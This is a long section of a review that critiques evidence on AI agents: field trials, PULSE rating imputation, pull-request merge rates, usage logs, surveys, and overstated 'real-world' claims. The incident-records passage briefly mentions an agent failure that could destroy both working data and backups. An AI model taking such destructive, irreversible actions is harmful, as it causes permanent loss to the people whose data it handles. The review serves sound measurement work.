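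METR has also used methods without random assignment. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this figure, and its first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

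Even if everyone joined a trial, researchers would still have to decide what to measure. METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people did before, its effect on the tasks they do now, and its effect on the value of their work. For example, an agent might take an hour to build a dashboard that would take a person a week. The time saved is large, but if nobody would have spent a week on the dashboard, the gain in value is much smaller.

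### Ratings from 15,000 users of a coding agent

The trials described so far mostly compare AI with no AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that this is true of randomized field experiments with developers generally. But people who build agents usually want to know whether a new model or feature is better than the current one.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people use through a website. The researchers assigned a version to each conversation, in over 36,000 sessions with more than 15,000 users doing their own programming work. Each time the agent stopped, the website asked the user to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars.

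Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, which left 1,747 rated sessions from nearly 1,000 people, with an average of 4.07 stars. Most users contributed a single session, so clustering is much less of a concern than in METR's trial, where a few people each contributed a lot of work.

The choice of model affected satisfaction most. Satisfaction was about 6% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by about 3%. Condensing the agent's memory of a long conversation sooner saved about half a cent per step, by the researchers' estimate, and did not noticeably lower satisfaction.

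### Filling in the missing ratings

Chen and colleagues also wanted to use the 95% of sessions that nobody rated. Their framework, PULSE, trains a model on the rated sessions to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent pushed code to the project near the end. It then estimates the average satisfaction for each version of the agent as:

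average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose people rated 150 sessions with one version, and the average was 4.0 stars. The model predicts an average of 4.2 for those same sessions and 4.0 for 3,000 unrated ones. Its predictions for the rated sessions are 0.2 stars too high on average. If its predictions for the unrated sessions are too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when the two predicted averages are compared, and the 0.2-star drop suggests that the unrated sessions went somewhat worse. The researchers multiply this drop by a weight λ, normally between 0 and 1 and larger when the predictions are better, and subtract the result from the average human rating. If λ is 0.5, the estimate falls from 4.0 to 3.9. They do this for both versions and subtract one estimate from the other.

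The method requires rated and unrated sessions to come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues compared the two groups on all 15 features and found only one moderate difference: people who gave ratings had sent more messages. Users who gave no rating could still be less happy in ways that the features don't capture. Differences between the two groups could also affect one version more than another. In rated sessions, people sent 32% fewer messages to GPT-5. If people who write less are also less likely to leave a rating, the ratings for GPT-5 may come from a less typical group of its users.

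According to Chen and colleagues, PULSE narrowed the confidence intervals by 39.5% on average. In the comparison of the two Claude models, the interval from ratings alone included zero (−4.0% to 11.8%), while the interval from PULSE did not (2.0% to 8.1%).

This improvement is larger than the formula should allow. With the best choice of λ, the width of the interval shrinks by a factor of about:

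√(1 − r² × N / (n + N))

Here n is the number of rated sessions, N is the number of unrated ones, and r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The best reported correlation is 0.29. With 20 times as many unrated sessions as rated ones, this correlation would make the intervals about 4% narrower. Narrowing them by 39.5% would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model was trained on the rated sessions, so it predicted them much better than new ones. In that case the intervals are too narrow, and the smaller differences, such as the benefit of showing a plan, are less certain than they look.

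### Ratings and benchmarks disagree

Chen and colleagues sorted the sessions into seven kinds of task and compared the ratings for each kind with a benchmark that tests similar work. Positive figures favour GPT-5 and negative figures favour Claude Sonnet 4:

| Kind of task | Difference in user ratings | Difference on benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests for code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Repairing automated build checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
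| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Deep research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing programs from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven kinds of task. A developer choosing by benchmark scores would have picked GPT-5, which users of this product liked less overall.

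The count of four out of seven is uncertain, though. Each kind of task has at least 35 ratings, and the prediction errors suggest that individual ratings vary by about 1.2 stars. Even with 35 ratings for each model, the margin of error on a difference would be more than half a star, or about 14% of the average rating. Only two of the seven rating differences are larger than that. The difference for repairing build checks agrees with the benchmark, while the one for writing programs from scratch is the best evidence of a real conflict. The researchers also report a weak negative correlation between the two columns, but the seven pairs in the table give a weak positive one, about 0.3, and seven pairs are too few for either to mean much.

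User satisfaction doesn't show that the code is correct. Users rate the agent as soon as it stops, before they have spent time using the code, so a program that looks finished may get five stars and fail a few days later. Ratings correlated only slightly (0.12) with whether the agent pushed its code to the project, which is itself an imperfect sign that the work was good.

Six of the ten authors list OpenHands as an affiliation. This gives them a stake in the planning feature and in the conclusion that companies with live users can learn things benchmark designers can't, but no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's model over OpenAI's. The raw code is private, so outsiders will have to check the analysis using an anonymized set of features.

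### An agent that interviews job applicants

In METR's trial, developers decided what to do with the AI's suggestions. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested an agent that conducted job interviews on its own over voice calls.

ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes a trial in which the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions used its own AI interviewer, Anna AI, to help fill 48 real postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the company received 70,884 applications, and that the 67,056 eligible ones were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, the AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

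Applicants whom the agent interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to an abstract of the study in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more of them started work and 17% more were still employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Jabarian and Henkel conclude from the transcripts that the agent brought out more information relevant to hiring because it ran more consistent interviews than people did while still responding to each applicant.

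Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that candidates interviewed by AI were more likely to stay in their jobs, but the 17% increase in retention is measured across all applicants, including those who never got an offer. If 18% more people started and 17% more remained after a month, new hires interviewed by AI were about as likely to stay as those interviewed by humans. That is still a good result, because the company hired more people without any sign that they were worse. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

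eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the agent's interviews, that applicants found it less natural, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews. Recruiters may have made more offers because the interviews were more informative, because they spent longer reviewing them, or both. The trial can't separate these effects because it compares the two ways of working as a whole, though that is the comparison a company needs when deciding whether to adopt the agent.

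*Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Henkel and Jabarian, 2025) is about as strong as a field trial of an agent gets. It is a natural field experiment in Harrison and List's sense, it has thousands of times as many people as METR's trial, and its main outcomes are jobs rather than opinions. Henkel and Jabarian registered the design in March 2025, before the results existed, so readers can check that the three groups were part of the plan. However, the trial covers only one agent at one company. Its precision comes from the number of applicants, and the company that could provide the most applicants also built the agent.

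*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a second hiring experiment. It is a natural field experiment on interviews in which applicants submit their answers to a website without talking to anyone, and an AI system may assess the answers. The difference between an agent and a grader can be narrow. Both experiments concern "AI interviews", but only Anna AI holds a conversation and has to decide what to ask next.

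### Cost, delay and the choice of site

Field trials are expensive because participants' time is expensive. The developers in METR's first trial spent about 490 hours on their tasks, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000 in pay alone. Lijo calculates that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers, and the pay would exceed $400,000 at the same hourly rate. Studies with fixed tasks are cheaper. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that it would cost about $10,000 per new model to have software engineers do 50 one-hour tasks with it. Companies with a popular product can run trials for much less because they don't have to pay their users.

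Trials with developers' own work tend to have few participants, partly because of cost. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes these small numbers and gives METR's trial and a study of 19 people as examples. In the 19-person study, AI resolved only about half of the developers' real tasks.

Trials also take long enough that newer models come out before the results are published. Each comparison on OpenHands lasted two to three weeks. GPT-5 came out after the first comparison had ended, so Chen and colleagues never compared it directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time ICML published the results in 2026, developers had newer models to choose from. METR published its first trial in July 2025, a few months after most of the work was done, and the main models used in it were already out of date. Trials therefore estimate the effects of older agents, but their findings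 about people stay relevant longer, such as the finding that developers can misjudge their own speed by some 40 percentage points.

Spillover can distort even a large trial. Suppose PSG had a fixed number of vacancies and filled them from all of its applicants together. Each extra offer to someone the agent had interviewed would then mean one fewer offer for everyone else. The comparison would show a gain of 12%, but if the agent interviewed everyone, the company would hire no more people than before. Whether this happened depends on the number of vacancies. Researchers can't detect it by assigning individual applicants, though they could by assigning whole postings, of which there were only 48.

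Researchers also need a site that agrees to host the trial, and such sites aren't typical. METR's developers maintained mature projects with strict standards, OpenHands attracts people who like trying new coding agents, and PSG hires for similar jobs in large numbers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if AI's effect varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeats of METR's first trial could give anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase, even with no progress in AI. The probability that AI slows developers down on average would be between 66% and 79%. Running the trial in several different kinds of company would narrow that range, but adding developers from the same kind of project would hardly change it.

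## Observation of agents already in use

Observational studies analyse how people already use agents. Researchers don't assign anyone to a condition, so these studies avoid the refusals that distorted METR's second trial. Their data come from product logs, public code contributions, incident records, and surveys of people who run agents. They can cover millions of sessions and include uses that benchmark designers would not have thought of. But people choose which agent to use and which tasks to give it, so a difference in results may come from those choices.

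### Pull requests by people and agents

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project can merge or reject. Coding agents often label theirs, for example with a bot's name or a standard prefix, so researchers can find them by searching GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests by five agents this way. They compared 7,122 of these, all from popular projects, with 6,628 that people had made to the same group of projects. Their dataset, AIDev, has since grown to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, covering the period up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*).

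The last column below is calculated from the first two:

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

The merged and rejected shares don't add up to 100%, presumably because some pull requests were still open when data collection ended. The remainder is nearly 30% for Copilot and only 3% for Devin. Devin's merge rate is therefore 11 points higher than Copilot's if all pull requests are counted, but four points lower if only merged and rejected ones are.

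Other researchers have filtered the same dataset differently. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had commented on, in projects with permissive licences. Copilot's acceptance rate is 68.0% in their sample and 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Without knowing the filter, a reader can't tell from either figure whether Copilot was doing well or badly.

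Code can also be merged without anyone checking it. Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58.2% of the agents' pull requests and 75.3% of people's. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports a more recent merge rate of 91.5% for Claude Code, but warns that a high merge rate and a low review rate mean the agent is merging its own work. The rise from 52.5% may therefore reflect better code, less checking, or a different sample of projects.

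Rejection is just as ambiguous. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which researchers labelled agents' rejected pull requests by hand. Most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. Of these reasons, only a failed build or test is clearly a fault in the code.

### Attempts that never become public

Public leaderboards such as the one described in *aavetis/PRarena* (Willison, 2025) report the share of pull requests that are merged as a "success rate". In an online discussion, *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*, a developer who works on coding agents at GitHub objected that products open pull requests at different stages. Codex users work on the code in private and publish it once they are satisfied, while some other products open a draft immediately.

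Suppose a programmer asks an agent for ten changes, discards four in private, and publishes six, of which the project merges five. The public success rate is 83%, but it would have been 50% if the agent had opened a draft pull request for every attempt. The GitHub developer who makes this argument has an interest in it, since Copilot had the lowest rate in the first AIDev comparison, but the arithmetic is correct.

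Session records can fill some of this gap. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects prompts, reasoning and tool calls from sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform, including sessions that failed. However, nearly all the sessions are from Copilot's cloud agent, and the dataset doesn't include the resulting commits (saved code changes).

### Who gets the easy tasks

Even if researchers could see every attempt, they would still need to know what people had asked for. Suppose the lamp shop's programmers use two coding agents on its website. They accept 80% of agent A's work on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. Agent B is slightly better at both, with 85% and 45%, so the programmers give it most of the hard tasks:

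| | Easy tasks accepted | Hard tasks accepted | All tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Agent B | 17 of 20 (85%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

Agent A appears to lead by 19 points, although it is worse at both kinds of task. The shop can correct for this by calculating both agents' scores for the same mix of tasks. With half easy and half hard tasks, A would score 60% and B 65%. To do this, the shop needs a record of which tasks were hard, and both agents must have done enough tasks of each kind. The correction also won't help if the programmers save the very hardest tasks for B, because "hard" then means something different for each agent.

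Agents in real use do different kinds of work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign reported issues to Copilot, while Devin can explore the code independently and select tasks through a chat or web interface. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, and new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation tends to have a higher acceptance rate than an equally capable agent that mostly adds features.

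Comparing agents within each type of task can change the ranking. Codex had a much higher overall acceptance rate than Devin (77.9% against 61.6%), but Devin was ahead on writing tests (64.7% against 59.6%). That reversal could easily be chance, since none of the differences between agents in writing tests was statistically significant after Pinna and colleagues corrected for making 64 comparisons. Codex's lead was larger on bug fixes (83.0% against 45.6%) than overall, so the mix of task types doesn't explain most of its advantage. Private drafts might explain some of it, as might the difficulty of the bugs, since a "fix" can be anything from a spelling correction to a week's work.

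A stricter comparison holds the people and projects constant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote themselves. But the developers chose which changes to give the agent, and they might have given it tedious jobs or speculative ones they didn't mind having rejected.

### What usage logs record

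The company that runs an agent can also see work that never becomes a pull request. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed GitHub Copilot's logs of 13.5 million sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes and contained three requests from the user, but the mean length was 62.6 minutes because a few sessions ran for hours. The agent started 87% of the calls to the language model without waiting for a person.

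To protect privacy, the researchers collected no prompts, code or model outputs, so they can see that a command failed but not whether the finished code was correct. The logs also don't show whether a user who left after four minutes got what she wanted or gave up. With 3.2 million users, the sampling error is tiny, yet METR's trial with 16 developers shows more about whether an agent saves time. The logs do suit the study's purpose of helping engineers design the computer systems that run agents.

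Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs to study how much people let agents do alone. The company measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasted, from when the agent started working until it stopped. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

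An agent that spends 45 minutes on a turn may be building something ambitious or retrying the same broken command. In the Copilot logs, about 9% of turns contained repeated failures and retries. These turns had a median of 36 model calls, compared with nine or fewer for every other type of turn. Anthropic itself calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model would finish the same work sooner.

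Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but selection could produce part of the pattern. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the share of sessions without step-by-step approval would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

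Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts individual calls rather than whole jobs. If the lamp shop's agent reads 99 records and then emails a refund notice to the wrong customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the job has gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents agents that make many calls, and that it often can't tell real actions from tests.

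The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this figure isn't directly comparable to turn length. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a user whose agent fails half of such tasks has good reason to check on it sooner.

### Matching adopters with earlier developers

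Some observational studies construct a comparison group afterwards. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They chose earlier developers because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

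Developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and finally agents that work alone made 180% more commits. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions for users) by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They attribute the shrinking effect to stages that still depend on people, such as code review.

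The main threat to this design is that people may adopt an agent because they are about to start a large project. They would then have written more code anyway, most of it long before any release. Demirer and colleagues checked for this bias by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by confirming that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. They also compared their autocomplete results with those of a field experiment. These checks make the study much stronger evidence of an effect than a merge rate, but they can't rule out every difference between adopters and others. The outcomes are still counts of activity, and the study measures software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

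### Incident records

Logs and merge rates describe what usually happens, and incident records add accounts of specific failures. Jarmak includes 100 records from practitioners alongside academic studies and benchmarks, and discusses an incident involving a database. The same failure could affect both the working data and the data needed for recovery, and a warning in the agent's instructions would not have changed what it could access. Engineers can respond to a single case like this by moving the backups somewhere the agent cannot access.

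Incident records can't show how common such failures are. Ten reports of lost data might come from a thousand agents or ten million, and companies may fix some failures without reporting them. A popular agent will also collect more reports than an obscure one with the same failure rate. Jarmak argues that engineers can introduce controls before they know how often a problem occurs, which makes sense when the control is easy to add and the loss could be permanent.

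### Asking the people who run agents

Logs rarely show how a company decided that its agent was good enough. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked the people who build agents, interviewing 20 teams and collecting 306 survey responses. Of these responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Only 111 respondents stated their system's stage, so some of the other responses may also have been about working systems. The abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version gives only the 86.

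Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 (75%) used no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests like those PULSE analysed at OpenHands. The other five built their own benchmarks. Some teams said benchmarks were hard to create because each client needed different tools, or because regulated industries had no public data. A team building an insurance agent learned about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

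In the survey, 23 of the 31 respondents with deployed systems who answered the question (74%) said they used human checking. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 57% to 86%. The abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose grading by a language model. The answers therefore show that human checking was common, but not that it was each team's main method. The survey's 74% and the interviews' 75% come from different samples, so they don't support a combined claim about "three-quarters of teams".

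Human checking can also mean either a safeguard or an evaluation. If staff at the lamp shop approve every refund before the agent pays it, the check protects customers. It becomes an evaluation only if someone records how often the staff overrule the agent. Pan and colleagues count both under the same heading.

The respondents weren't a random sample. The researchers began with teams at large technology companies in their professional network and expanded from there. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents and a meetup about agents in production, in an online course, and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. All the answers came from people who build agents, who may see their systems differently from the people who use them.

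The analysis also concentrates on systems that survived. Among deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and the ICML page's summary for general readers states that "the best agents are deliberately simple". To support that claim, the researchers would need to know how many simple agents failed. If most abandoned agents also took at most ten steps, simplicity would not explain success. In the full survey, prototypes and research systems did tend to take more steps, which fits the interviewed teams' accounts of limiting their agents for reliability. But many of those prototypes were still in development and had not failed.

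### What "deployed" can mean

Pan and colleagues call a system "deployed" if it is in production, meaning its intended users use it in a live setting, or in a pilot, meaning it has been released to a controlled group. Their questionnaire also included a question about how many people use the system each day, to which respondents could answer zero. Of the 35 people in the full survey who reported their number of users, about 43% had hundreds of daily users, and 26% had between tens of thousands and over a million.

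At the lamp shop, any of these events could lead someone to write that it had "deployed" its refund agent:

| Meaning | What the shop did | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Put a link to the agent on its website | Customers can use it |
| Piloted | Offered it to 50 customers for two weeks | The shop was willing to try it on a small scale |
| Used daily | Let it handle 300 requests a day | Customers reach it regularly, perhaps because they have no alternative |
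| Evaluated in use | Had an auditor check a sample of its decisions | How often the checked decisions were right |

Only the last one measures performance. The others show that the software runs and that somebody accepted the cost and risk of using it. That is useful to know, particularly for an agent that has to work with old company software, but an agent can be used every day and still do its job badly. For example, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop in Project Vend served real customers for about a month and lost money.

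The term "adoption" is vague because studies count different agents, and adoption rates don't measure how often agents succeed. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents, a figure that covers several agents that people run in different ways. *AgentLogs* reports that 2.18% of popular repositories had adopted a single platform, GitHub's cloud agent platform.

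Continued use is stronger evidence that an agent is useful when people have an alternative. If the shop's customers can choose between the agent and the old web form, and those who have tried both keep returning to the agent, they probably find it useful. If the shop has removed the form, the same number of conversations shows only that customers still want refunds. Even when customers have a choice, their continued use is better evidence of convenience than of accuracy, because a customer who is refunded $20 too much has no reason to switch back to the form.

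## What papers claim from each type of evaluation

Papers on agents measure task success far more often than they measure what people gain from using the agent. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025. It found technical metrics, such as accuracy and speed, in 83% of the papers, safety metrics in 53%, economic metrics in 30%, and human-centred metrics, such as trust and ease of use, also in 30%. Only 15% of the papers had both technical and human-centred metrics, and 5% measured anything over time.

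The reviewers coded metrics rather than study designs. A paper counted as human-centred if it reported any human-centred metric, including satisfaction scores from a language model standing in for a user. The share of papers that tested agents with people may therefore be lower than the 30% counted as human-centred.

The review also gives separate figures for academic and industry papers, and these don't fit the totals. Technical metrics appear in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, so the overall share should lie between those figures, but it is 83%. The discrepancy is larger for papers that use both technical and human-centred metrics. Human-centred metrics appear in 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers, so at least 30% of academic papers and 44% of industry papers must use both kinds, but the overall figure is 15%. The appendix uses more than one base for its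 percentages, which might explain the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Technical metrics are more common than human-centred ones in every version, so that finding is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues conclude that the industry's productivity claims are premature. Their count supports this in that few papers collect the evidence such claims need, but it doesn't show that agents fail to raise productivity. Their examples of failure in healthcare include covid-19 tools and a self-diagnosis chatbot from 2021, which predate the agents in the review.

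### Benchmarks for public offices

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing benchmarks could help a government office choose an agent. They derived six criteria from research on public administration. The tasks should be realistic, depend on one another like steps in a process, and come from public-sector work or follow the same rules. The benchmark should also report a main performance score (which all benchmarks do), cost, and fairness, meaning how results differ between groups of people.

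In one review, a language model screened 1,304 papers and identified 518 with a new benchmark for agents. Of these, 308 had realistic tasks, 94 of the 308 also linked the tasks into a process, and eight of the 94 concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness.

Rystrøm and colleagues found that none of 518 benchmarks met all six of their criteria, but the language model they used to judge the benchmarks often disagreed with human experts about which were process-based. They argue that their conclusion is safe because the model generally accepted more than the experts did, though on a sample labelled by both, it accepted only 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, where people accepted 24%. A better reason to trust the result is that only one benchmark reported both cost and fairness, so at most one could have met all six criteria, however the model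 judged the benchmarks' tasks. The separate shares, about 21% reporting cost and 1.9% reporting fairness, may be more useful to a buyer than the finding that none met all six.

### The claims each type supports

A benchmark that also measures cost and fairness is more informative, but it is still a benchmark. NeurIPS, the AI conference, asks authors to confirm that their claims match their results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. *ACED-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents investigate causes, for example, limits its claims to artificial worlds. The table applies the same rule to each type of evaluation.

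| Type | Strongest claim it supports | Claim often drawn from it | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agent A passes more of these tasks than agent B, with these scaffolds and budgets | The agent can do this share of the job | A representative sample of the job, and the time people spend checking and correcting |
| Benchmark with simulated users | Agent A copes better than agent B with this simulator | The agent will serve this share of customers correctly | Conversations with real customers |
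| Small user study | People run into these difficulties | Users prefer the agent | A larger sample of the intended users, with something at stake |
| Open-world evaluation | An agent did this at least once, with this budget and help | Agents can now do this job | Repeated runs, including the failures |
| Field trial | Access to the agent changed this outcome by about this much, for these people at this time | AI has this effect on the whole occupation | Trials at other sites and with newer agents |
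| Observational study | People use the agent in these ways, with these results | The agent caused the results | A comparable group without the agent |

### From a success rate to time saved

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 60 minutes each. Someone checks every result and redoes the failures by hand. The expected human time per task is:

c + (1 − p) × h

Whether an agent that scores 80% on a benchmark saves time depends on how long its results take to check. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and a person checks the agent's result and redoes the task if it is wrong. If checking takes 15 minutes, the expected time is 15 + 0.2 × 60, or 27 minutes, which saves more than half. If checking takes 50 minutes, the expected time is 62 minutes, which is slower than doing the task by hand. The agent saves time only if checking takes less than 48 minutes.

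The formula also holds only if the tasks the agent fails take no longer by hand than the others. If the agent succeeds on tasks that take 45 minutes by hand and fails on those that take two hours, the average is still 60 minutes, but with 15 minutes of checking the expected time rises from 27 minutes to 39. A two-minute check that catches half the failures would cut the expected time from 27 minutes to eight, but one finished task in ten would be wrong.

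In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman argues that customers want to know the price per task. An expensive model that gets the work right the first time may cost less than a cheap one that needs many retries and human corrections. Price per task is the right measure for a buyer, but a benchmark can measure only the model's share of it unless someone also times the people who check and correct the model's work.

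Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 met or exceeded human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. A buyer can't use this kind of comparison with experts as p in the formula either, because work slightly worse than an expert's may still be usable, and a client might reject both the model's work and the expert's.

### "Real-world", "in production" and "in the wild"

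These phrases can describe the tasks, the people or the setting, and readers may assume that they cover all three.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe *AlphaEval* as "a production-grounded benchmark of 94 tasks sourced from seven companies deploying AI agents". That is accurate because the companies supplied real requirements. The paper's subtitle, "Evaluating Agents in Production", overstates the design, because the agents did the tasks in sandboxes. Lu and colleagues also write that agents show "significant degradation on production tasks", because the best combination of model and scaffold scored only 64.41 out of 100. Degradation implies a fall in performance, which can't be shown by comparing a score on this test with a higher score on a different one. They could have measured a fall by running the same agents on the same tasks with the requirements tidied up. Their comparison of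 scaffolds is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares agents trained with two kinds of simulated user. It presents a study with people recruited through Prolific as a test of "real-world transfer". In the study, 36 participants held 239 conversations with the agents, in random order and without knowing which agent they had, so the comparison between agents is well designed. But the instructions told participants to play a customer in set tasks from τ²-bench. The study therefore tested transfer from simulated users to human role-players, but "real-world" suggests customers with purchases of their own.

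OpenAI states on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model is more efficient at real knowledge work. The figures that follow come from simulations of response times on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, and the tasks may well resemble office work, but OpenAI didn't measure anyone's actual office work. It also reports that tasks on another benchmark, Mind2Web, finish 1.9 times faster than before. OpenAI concludes that the model can take on many everyday tasks "faster than you can". A speed-up over the previous product doesn't establish this, because the claim depends on how long a person takes.

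Some authors use "real-world" only to describe where the tasks come from. The full title of TheAgentCompany, a popular benchmark, includes "Consequential Real World Tasks". *WorkWorlds* (2026) explains that agents in TheAgentCompany work in a simulated software company with simulated colleagues, so their mistakes have no consequences for anyone. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) offers "104 Real-World Challenges" based on cases that users posted online. Its designers removed questions that a simple search could answer, which makes the test harder but also means that scores can't be used to estimate how many of those users' requests an agent could handle.

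The word "online" can be similarly misleading. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026) reports an "online adoption rate" of 46.63%, which is the share of an AI model's replies that engineers accepted in a retrospective study of 1,000 support tickets. "Acceptance rate on past tickets" would have been more accurate.

Other papers use these words fairly. The full title of *Memphis* (2026) calls it a case study in "Seeding an Agent Task from a Model's Real-World Attempt". "Real-World" describes the earlier attempt, which supplied messages and receipts, and the paper makes clear that a language model simulates the environment in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues subtitled their two tests of research agents "Early evidence from two case studies", so readers learn the sample size before the result.

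In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 live shopping, travel and service websites to a sales agent called Javo, a rival agent or no agent. The phrase "in the wild" fits this setting. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%) compared with no agent. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo. The revenue figure is meant to subtract refunds up to 30 October, but the paper came out that month, so some of those refunds may not have been subtracted.

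The same paper's comparison with human sales staff is weaker. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo bought something or became a customer lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. But Javo greeted visitors in its own chat window, while the staff used each site's usual one. Different kinds of people may therefore have started chats with Javo and with staff, and random assignment of visitors doesn't correct for that.

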